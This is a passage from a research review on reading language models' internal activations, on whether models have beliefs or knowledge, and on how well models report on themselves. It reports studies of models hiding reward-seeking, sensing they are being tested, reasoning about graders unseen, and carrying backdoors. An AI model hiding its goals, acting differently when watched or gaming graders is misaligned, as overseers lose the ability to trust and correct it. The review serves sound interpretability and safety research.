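| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The translators had no advantage. They might have worked out from the activations that the text mentioned the United States and then answered from their own knowledge. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a text from its activations and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again got 64% right on average.

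They then ran a test in which the target knew things that the translator didn't. They invented people, gave them favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained the target on their biographies. When a person's attributes matched what one might guess from the name, the trained translator named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, it was right 3% of the time. When the attributes were also invented, it got nothing right, although the target had learned those facts.

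Li and colleagues also trained the translator on facts about invented people. Averaged over six attributes, it was right 24% of the time when the target had learned the same kind of facts and 27% of the time when the target had never learned them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing accounts for some of the correct answers, but the translator did no worse when the target lacked the facts. A user who asked it what the target knew would have been told what the translator itself knew.

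### Checking a description by turning it back into numbers

Li and colleagues tested translators that answer questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained translators at Anthropic in a different way. One model turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and a second model tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction $\hat{h}(z)$ close to the original:

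$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h-\hat{h}(z)\big\rVert^2 .$$

No one has to supply correct descriptions or know in advance which questions to ask. The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture. That share rose from about 0.3–0.4 at the start of this training to 0.6–0.8.

The translator could earn the same reward by copying the text that the target was reading. Its descriptions are under 500 tokens, so it can't copy all of a long text, but it sometimes quotes whole sentences. A third model, Claude Opus 4.5, also influenced the descriptions. Before the main training, the translator learned to imitate summaries by Opus, which had received only the text and had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

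Their best evidence that the descriptions reflect something in the target comes from editing them. They told Claude Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the translation of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the target's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't contain the answer, so it seems to have changed something the model used to choose a number. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur when they tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

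The translations also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English. References to Russian appeared in them well before the model began its reply, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

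Another use is to detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations from 50 random tokens in each of a set of transcripts, and counted a transcript if any of the translations referred to a test. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, and more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 safety and capability tests. In seven of those ten tests, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate fell or stayed the same when they made the tests more realistic. They don't treat the rate as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In one test, where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the translations mentioned testing less often than the model did.

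Many details in the translations are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the translator named a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and so are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows whether claims about what the model is thinking are wrong as often.

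### Newer controls

Changing the target model while keeping the text and the translator the same is a good way to test whose knowledge the translator reports. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test on three versions of the same model, each concealing a different secret word. The translator had been trained only on the original model. When all three versions processed identical text, it named the correct secret word at 12% to 25% of the positions. A translator that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answers for all three, and this one couldn't have learned the words in training, because it was never trained on these versions. So translators can report information that comes only from the target.

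Such hits mean little unless one also counts how often the translator names a word for the wrong model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these false alarms were rare for most words. But for one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of versions that had nothing to do with books. Two translators can also describe the same activation quite differently. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the answers of an activation oracle and the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder shared only a minority of their concepts.

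A translator's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that the concept may still be present in the activation. Oracles also normally give no indication of how reliable their answers are. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence on the secret-word task. If the investigator can list the possible answers, the best method is to have the oracle score each one, which gave higher accuracy for all four oracles they tested. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for has no such list.

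In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests closer to the tasks people want translators for. In one, Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. It received either the text or translations of its own activations from four to eight places in the text. It did better with the translations for almost all of the 32 ways of asking each question, whereas the translations in Li and colleagues' study didn't beat the text. This suggests that Qwen's activations contained judgements that the model didn't express when asked directly. But some of the improvement could come from the translator, which began as a copy of Qwen and then had further training. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so there was less for a translator to add.

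In another test, researchers examined whether a translation could show that a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square on an incorrect option. The researchers removed the hint to see whether the answer changed, and asked a judge to predict the result from the translation. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped much, possibly because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

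As Bazzani and Mossing continued to train their translators, the reconstructions kept improving, but the translations became less informative about a book's period and about the methods behind the model's answers to mathematics problems. The training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what an investigator wants to know. Briefly rewarding true claims and penalising false ones at the end of training reduced the number of false claims, but doing so throughout training made the translations vague. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, also list vagueness among the main problems with oracles. They found that four changes to the training made oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

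Despite these problems, Anthropic's researchers use translators when they audit models before release. According to Bazzani and Mossing, they found cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reply mentioned one. Such tools matter more as models write out less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

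## When an internal state counts as belief or knowledge

A thermostat has a part that changes with the room's temperature and switches the heating on and off. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, but few people would say that it believes the room is cold. Probes and translators show that a language model's activations carry information about many things. Calling any of this information belief or knowledge requires something more, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what that is.

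### What a state is about

A belief is about something, so a theory of belief must explain what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories. One is that representation depends on information, so a state represents whatever it correlates with under suitable conditions, such as those in which a species evolved or a network learned. For example, some neurons in the visual system represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such an edge is in view. The other is that representation depends on use, so a state represents cats if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. Researchers can look for information with probes and for use with interventions such as steering.

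An internal state can correlate with several things at once, so a probe trained to detect truth may instead be detecting what most people accept. Chalmers thinks that explaining representation in terms of information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. This approach also makes error hard to explain. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Fred Dretske's strict definition, on which a state carries the information that it is raining only if it is certain to be raining given that state. A state that met this definition could never be wrong, although beliefs can be. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can be wrong later.

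How a system uses an internal state isn't enough to establish what it believes, because its behavior depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. Someone might take an umbrella because they expect rain and want to stay dry, or because they expect sun and want shade. Similarly, a model that gives a wrong answer might have a false belief and the goal of helping, or a true belief and the goal of misleading.

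Many theories therefore combine the two ideas, and a well-known experiment with the board game Othello tested both. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes could then use its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. Chalmers adds that when researchers changed the activations so that a probe would detect a white piece in place of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The activations both tracked the board and guided the network's play, which is good evidence of representation, but only for one small, well-defined subject.

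### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for calling an internal state of a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for the accuracy of their forecasts. A language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money, but researchers can read and change every number inside it, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for an internal mark of truth.

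Accuracy means that the state should mostly be right about things the model is in a position to know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Someone interpreting an unknown language also starts with simple matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, rather than with monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy over reasonableness given the training text because reasonableness is much harder to test. Reasonableness might seem fairer, since a model trained only on lies would have good reason to believe them. The consistency search they ran on a Llama model fails the accuracy criterion because what it found had almost nothing to do with truth.

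Coherence means that the state should obey the rules of logic and probability, and that it should cover combinations of statements as well as single ones. For any two statements $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A) + P(B) - 1 \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\{P(A),\,P(B)\}.$$

If a probe assigns "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Proust was a French author" 0.8, then to be consistent it must assign their conjunction a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, regardless of their order. A tester can check this without knowing whether the statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" still have to add up to 1. Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail this kind of test. They did poorly on negated statements, so they must often have classified a statement and its negation the same way.

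Uniformity means that one method of reading the state should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This requirement is practical. If a model represented truth in a different place for every subject, it might still track the truth, but researchers wouldn't know where to look when testing it on a new question. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was different for positive and negative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity and expect better methods to help. For instance, probes for complicated statements work better in later layers, so a method that chose the layer to suit the statement could still count as uniform.

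The use criterion says that a model should draw on the state, as it would on a belief, when working out what to write. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. When researchers change "people" from plural to singular inside a model, they know that the next word should change from "are" to "is". But the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goals, which nobody has measured, because a model that aims to deceive needs true beliefs as much as one that aims to inform.

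*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model encodes a property labelled "audience expertise" without using it. Probes could read the property from the model's activations, but steering along that direction didn't change the model's writing as steering on other properties did. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another direction or layer might have worked. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

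Even a state that met all four criteria might not be a belief in the ordinary sense. For example, a model might keep a record of what well-informed writers accept. This record would be right about settled facts, mostly coherent, much the same across subjects and useful for predicting text. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that tests of accuracy and coherence can fail to distinguish truth from a property such as "most Westerners believe this", and it isn't obvious that the other two criteria rule it out. Their criteria also apply only to a single moment. People's beliefs mostly last from one day to the next and change when they learn something, but Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must do the same during a conversation.

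### A test of all four

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the criteria to a range of models. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and attention heads are the units within each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

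The larger models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which counts towards use. When the probes were trained on diverse data, their directions were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence with calibrated probes and by applying probes from one dataset to another, and found it only moderate. They got the most encouraging results from single attention heads. They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, an undemanding version of the view that a belief is whatever plays a belief's role.

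A moderate coherence score could come from errors in the probes or from incoherence in the models. Suppose a model's internal states are perfectly coherent, but a probe reads them correctly only 90% of the time. If the probe's errors on a statement and its negation are independent, it will label both true or both false, making the model appear incoherent, in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases.

Models do contradict themselves, though, even when no probe is involved. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this with multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so that a model can't seem inconsistent just because it picked a wrong answer. Larger size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further pretraining on code and mathematics did, but those models also made more logical errors.

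The result on uniformity can also be read in two ways. Training a probe on many subjects might reveal a single direction for truth that narrower training had missed, or it might produce a compromise between several directions that would work on the training subjects and fail on a new one. Steering along these directions changed what the models did, which makes the directions harder to dismiss as accidents of the data.

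### Five definitions of knowledge

People can believe things that are false, but they can't know them. Most philosophers also think a true belief can fall short of knowledge, for example if it is a lucky guess. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out what each would mean for a language model.

| Definition | A model knows a statement if | What a tester has to measure |
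|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is true, and the model believes it, everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it | Confidence in the statement and in a large sample of its consequences |
| Justified true belief | It is true, and the model believes it and has a justification | Confidence, plus sound reasoning or a training text that states the fact |
| Knowledge store | The model's store of knowledge contains it | Whether there is a component that holds what the model knows |
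| Intellectual virtue | It is true, and the model believes it only because of a process aimed at truth | The process that produced the answer, such as recall or guessing |
| Successful prediction | It is true, and the model probably believes it and its relevant consequences | Confidence in the statement and in related facts that matter for some task |

Researchers usually use a much simpler test. They give a model the start of a sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and credit it with the fact if it continues with "Berlin". Fierro and colleagues point out that the same model might say "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". The test measures belief in one sentence but not in its consequences, which the true-belief and prediction definitions both require.

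They tried three of the definitions on Llama 3 8B, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. It therefore failed the true-belief definition. It passed the justification test because it could give a step-by-step explanation of which features platypuses share with other mammals. It also passed the prediction test, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

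The failure reflects a problem with the definition more than with the model. A zoologist could say both that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, because people use the first sentence as a rule with exceptions. The strict definition also faces the problem of logical omniscience. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so the definition would leave people with very little knowledge.

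A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge, as the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued in 1963. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight in the same field. John's belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he is right only by luck. A language model could be right in the same way if it said that a novelist died in Vienna because it had confused her with another novelist who also died there.

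The written reasoning that Fierro and colleagues accept as a justification may not expose such a mistake because, as Chalmers notes, models often misstate the reasons for their answers. The definition based on intellectual virtue handles this case better because it depends on how the model reached its answer, but it is much harder to apply. One partial test is to remove an essential part of the question and see whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, it was probably guessing.

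Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half were philosophers and 36% computer scientists. The respondents rated their agreement with a plain statement of each definition on a five-point scale:

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge store | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
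| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Intellectual virtue did best overall in the survey, but nobody yet knows how to test for it properly. Successful prediction, the definition closest to what researchers measure, did poorly. The survey's wording may partly explain these results. It used the word "useful" to describe successful prediction, which may have put people off, and it left the demanding condition about consequences out of the definition of true belief.

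When asked whether language models know anything now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no. More people in both groups thought that language models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. There were only 38 computer scientists, so each one accounts for almost three percentage points and the smaller differences mean little. The answers about current models date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

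### One cause behind many answers

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) defines knowledge by how a model arrives at an answer, without requiring the model to have justifications or aim at the truth. The definition builds on the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and Davies wanted to explain when a system actually contains such a rule rather than just behaving as if it did.

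The same behaviour can fit several rules. A program that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs might be relying on pointy and floppy ears, or on slitted and round pupils. Some older AI systems stored their rules in a form that programmers could read, which Budding calls explicit knowledge. This differs from explicit knowledge in the sense of giving correct answers when asked. Tacit knowledge lies between merely behaving in a way that fits a rule and storing the rule in readable form. Nobody can simply read off the rule, but something inside the system makes it behave as the rule describes.

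Davies's main condition is that a family of related outputs must have a common cause inside the system. For example, two networks might complete sentences about tourist attractions and always give the same answers. In the first network, every sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower activates the same internal unit, which leads to "Paris". The second network has memorised each sentence separately, with its own path to "Paris". Researchers can tell them apart by changing what the shared unit leads to in the first network and changing the path for only the table's first sentence in the second network.

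| Sentence | Both networks before | Shared unit, after the change | Memorised sentences, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction of | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is in | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

Only the first network has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is. The last row matters because a change that made a network answer "Rome" to everything would not be evidence of knowledge about the Eiffel Tower. Budding uses this kind of test to answer W. V. Quine's objection to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know grammar. Quine asked how anyone could tell which set of rules guides speakers if many sets describe what they say equally well. Budding's answer is that two systems with the same behaviour can respond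 differently when someone changes their internal workings.

Davies himself thought that networks with distributed representations couldn't qualify. A shared mechanism needs something shared to respond to, but such a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations don't have to be identical. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, which may be enough to trigger the same processing. That is plausible, but similar representations don't guarantee the same processing. A sentence and its negation can have similar activations even though they should lead to different answers.

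Budding cites as evidence an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). They disrupted a model's activations for the name "Eiffel Tower" until it stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Certain middle layers were especially important. Meng and colleagues then edited the weights in one of these layers so that the model put the tower in Rome. The change carried over to differently worded prompts, and Chalmers mentions that the edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

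A common cause would be expected to produce this result, but it covers a limited family of outputs. According to Chalmers, the edited model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower" when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", and such edits seem to treat "cheese" and "fromage" as unrelated. Davies defined a common cause relative to a particular pattern of inputs and outputs, so a model could have tacit knowledge for questions that name the tower and lack it for questions that name the city. The reversal curse suggests that this often happens. Editing also doesn't prove that one place controlled many answers before the edit. It shows only that one place can do so, because researchers chose the new weights to produce the new answer.

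Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require the concept of a capital, but a common cause might operate in a system without that concept. The definition doesn't require truth either. After the edit, the mechanism that had produced "Paris" produced "Rome" and met Davies's main condition just as well. In that respect, tacit knowledge is closer to dispositional belief than to knowledge.

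### Whether a language model can believe or mean anything

Some philosophers and computer scientists deny that neural networks have beliefs or knowledge at all. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, for example, argued that a language model by itself has no real knowledge, since all it ever does is predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people who can tell where the food is tend to leave more of them. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict text. In a small example of this, the Othello network was trained only to predict moves and came to represent the board.

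This reply defeats the argument from training, but it shows only that a language model could have beliefs. As Levinstein and Herrmann say, whether any model does is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including carrying information, affecting behaviour and having a structure that mirrors what is represented, and argue that language models meet all five. But nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can follow plans, but it's less clear that their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

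Whether an internal state counts as a belief may depend on the system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are programs built around a language model that store observations and plans as ordinary sentences and act on them. It argues that these agents have beliefs and desires on several major theories. These include Jerry Fodor's theory, on which a belief is an internal representation that has a meaning and causes behaviour, and the view that to have a belief is to be disposed to act and think in certain ways. A language agent meets both conditions fairly directly, because its designers wrote it to consult its stored sentences before it acts. That doesn't show that the language model inside it has beliefs.

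Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a different objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that language models' outputs have no literal meaning because the models can't have the intentions that determine what words mean. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and what she has said depends on which she intended. Suppose she thinks it is an animal when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners naturally took her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument from ambiguous words to all words, since any sound or mark could have meant something else.

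A common answer is that a model can borrow its meanings from the people whose words it learned, just as someone who never met Aristotle can talk about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing still relies on somebody's intention. If Sita repeats an overheard remark about a bat, the original speaker's intention determines what she reports. But a sentence that a model composes from millions of texts usually has no original speaker whose intention could determine its meaning.

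The weaker premise is that models lack the relevant intentions. It rests partly on the claim that they learn only from text, which is no longer true of the many models that also process images. A model might also have different activations for the two kinds of bat, and those activations might determine whether its next sentence mentions wings or a wicket. They would then play at least part of the role that Sita's intention plays, and the dispute would be about whether to call them an intention.

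Even if the argument succeeds, it changes less than the paper's title suggests. It challenges the idea that a model that answers "Paris" has thereby said that Paris is the capital of France, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what models write.

Chalmers suggests that researchers can avoid these disputes by talking about generalised attitudes, which resemble beliefs and goals but don't require a mind, consciousness or understanding. The drawback is that even thermostats have them. Saying that a model has one doesn't establish whether the state will carry over to new questions and situations as a person's belief would, which is usually what people want to know. Chalmers also doubts that unreliability rules out belief, since people get many things wrong too. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time seems to have a false belief,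 while one whose answer changes with the wording seems to make different judgements on different occasions.

### Several readings of the same behaviour

Interpretivists think that having a belief consists in the best overall interpretation of one's behaviour including it, so there is no need to search for an inner mark of truth. The best interpretation is roughly the one that makes the person most rational and most often right. David Lewis described the interpreter's task as getting to know a man called Karl from scratch, starting with only the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only the person's behaviour.

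Two interpretations of a system may be equally good. For example, an AI agent might recommend the same investment fund to every client of a bank. It may believe that this fund will do best and want the clients to prosper, or believe that another fund will do better and want the bank to collect a higher fee. More evidence, such as how the agent invests the bank's own money, could help separate these interpretations. But Quine and Davidson argued that rival interpretations can remain possible even when all the evidence is in.

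*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies this argument to what Chalmers calls thought logging, a project to build a system that produces a running list of what an AI believes and wants, such as a chess program's goal of winning and its judgement that a certain queen move would achieve it. If several incompatible lists fit the AI equally well, the log will depend on choices made by the logging system's designers. The paper concludes that researchers must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints that allow only one interpretation.

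Researchers who can inspect a model's internals have some constraints on interpretation that Davidson's interpreter lacked. The two networks that completed sentences about the Eiffel Tower behaved identically, but a single intervention distinguished them. In the bank example, researchers might look for a representation of each fund's expected return and test whether changing it altered the recommendation. Such tests would narrow the possible interpretations but would not always leave only one. A state that passes every available test might still represent either what is true or what well-informed people accept, and an interpreter would need to find questions for which these have different answers.

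A more modest approach is to ask whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) develops a method for testing this and applies it to screening for chronic kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasts of the results of social science experiments. Such a method would not distinguish between two interpretations that predict the same choices everywhere, but it would count against one that predicts badly. If a model put a patient's risk of kidney disease at 60% and then advised against a cheap and harmless test, an observer would have little reason to treat that estimate as the model's belief, unless some goal explained the advice.

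## What a model can report about what it has learned

A model may write that a patient's risk of kidney disease is 60% while its output probabilities imply a different figure. People can ask a model about those probabilities, about patterns it learned in training, or about its current activations. Models are better at some of these reports than others. They can also produce a correct report through a process that has little to do with what they are describing.

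### Grammar judgements and probabilities

Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right, and use the answers to work out grammatical rules that the speakers themselves couldn't state. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether this method works on language models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. They took pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical ($S_1$) and one not ($S_2$), and measured how strongly a model's probabilities favoured the first:

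$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, told it to reply "1" or "2", and compared the probabilities of those two replies. They did this with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

The 21 open models tested had between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they tended to make mistakes on different pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two methods agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was about 0.25. For comparison, two methods that each got 90 out of 100 pairs right and shared three of their ten mistakes would have a kappa of 0.22.

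A model could still have some access to its own probabilities. If so, its answers should match them better than they match another model's. Differences in training could also produce a better match, so Song and colleagues included near-twins, such as Olmo models that differed only in their random starting weights. A model's answers predicted its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. The researchers found the same result when they examined only the largest models, and when they asked models which of two words better continued a text.

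This test is severe because the twins' probabilities are almost the same, so an advantage could show up only in the small differences between them. Asking which sentence is good English also differs slightly from asking which is more probable, and a model could answer from what grammar books say. The results for different sizes fit this explanation. Models with at least 70 billion weights identified the grammatical sentence more often when asked than when their probabilities were compared, while smaller models did better by probability. In large models, the stated judgement seems to be a separate and slightly better source of grammatical knowledge, rather than a poor reading of the probabilities.

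### Describing a range of answers

A user who asks a factual question may want to know which other answers the model considered. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that replies that the main city of France is probably Paris, with a confidence of 75%, but could also be Toulouse or Marseille. To check whether such a summary is faithful, they sample 50 ordinary answers from the model. They then take another answer, hide one word and have a second model guess it, first given the summary and then given the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the second model should assign the same probabilities to its guesses in both cases.

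In 94.2% of cases, this measure scored a good summary higher than one whose only fault was leaving out some possibilities and details. By this standard, even reasoning models struggled to describe their own range of answers. The summaries became faithful when written from a set of sampled answers. This solves the practical problem, but it relies on reading the model's output, which anyone with access to the model could do.

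Models can describe some distributions correctly and still fail to sample from them. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands heads with a probability of 0.005 and asked for one toss. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. When asked about distributions like this one, it named the type and parameters correctly at least 90% of the time for five of the six types tested. Larger models sampled no better. The best method that required no training removed only 19% of the error, because the model's probabilities were wrong, not just the way the software picked tokens. After training aimed at this problem, the probability of "Heads" fell to 0.041.

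*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated opinion polls. Asking a model once for the spread of answers in a population gave more accurate results than having it answer as one person after another and adding up the replies.

We can fairly say that the model knows the coin's distribution and fails to act on it, because the odds were in the prompt. But although 0.5% is correct for the coin, it would be a badly wrong estimate of how often the model itself would say "Heads", which is about two times in three.

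Knowing which number to trust is harder when the prompt doesn't supply one. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the destinations a model names one at a time with the percentages it gives when asked to spread its preferences over many airports, and found that the two were very different, even at a temperature of 1. The paper interprets the single choices as showing the model's favourite and the stated percentages as showing its beliefs. The mismatch alone doesn't establish this, because the percentages could also be something the model has learned to write, and no better evidence of its beliefs than the choices are.

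### Stated probabilities that don't add up

The coherence test for belief-like states also works on stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of no rain. Someone who trusted both numbers would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would spend $1.30 and get back $1 either way.

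Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this check on 160 items, each with three possible labels. For instance, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it didn't, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Qwen3.8-27B in two ways, by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first token and by asking it to write the probabilities down. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

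| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen, stated in writing | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 41.7% |

Qwen's stated numbers were much more coherent than its first-token probabilities, which favored "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs. The stated numbers erred in the opposite direction, giving slightly too much probability to "yes" overall, so they can't be a simple copy of the first-token probabilities. This supports Wagner and Abend's suggestion that stated probabilities may be more useful than output probabilities in assistants, at least for this model with its reasoning switched off.

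Coherence varies a great deal between models. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. But passing this test shows only that a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. A model could pass by answering the plain version of every "not" question and subtracting from 1, even if its probabilities had no connection with how often it is right or what it would say if sampled.

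### Patterns that no training text states

A model can sometimes report a fact that appears nowhere in its training data and can only be inferred by combining many documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Other models trained only on single coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write down its definition. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

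Presumably, the easiest way for training to improve the model's predictions was to make the code number work like another name for Paris. The model could already state many facts about Paris, so it could then state them about the coded city too. On this explanation, the model has learned something about the world and can put it into words without having to examine itself.

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained some models to make risky economic choices and others to write code with security flaws, using examples that never described the behaviour. When asked, the models could describe it anyway, and one wrote, "The code I write is insecure." Some could also tell whether they had a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. By default, they couldn't say what the trigger was.

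Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have used associations from pretraining. The internet contains plenty of insecure code alongside complaints that it is insecure, so training a model to write such code may also make the description "insecure" more probable. If a model already has a pattern of activations for unsafe code, training might just turn it on permanently, and the model could describe it as it would any other active concept. A rule such as favouring Canadian loan applicants would be a better test, because the model probably has no existing pattern for it.

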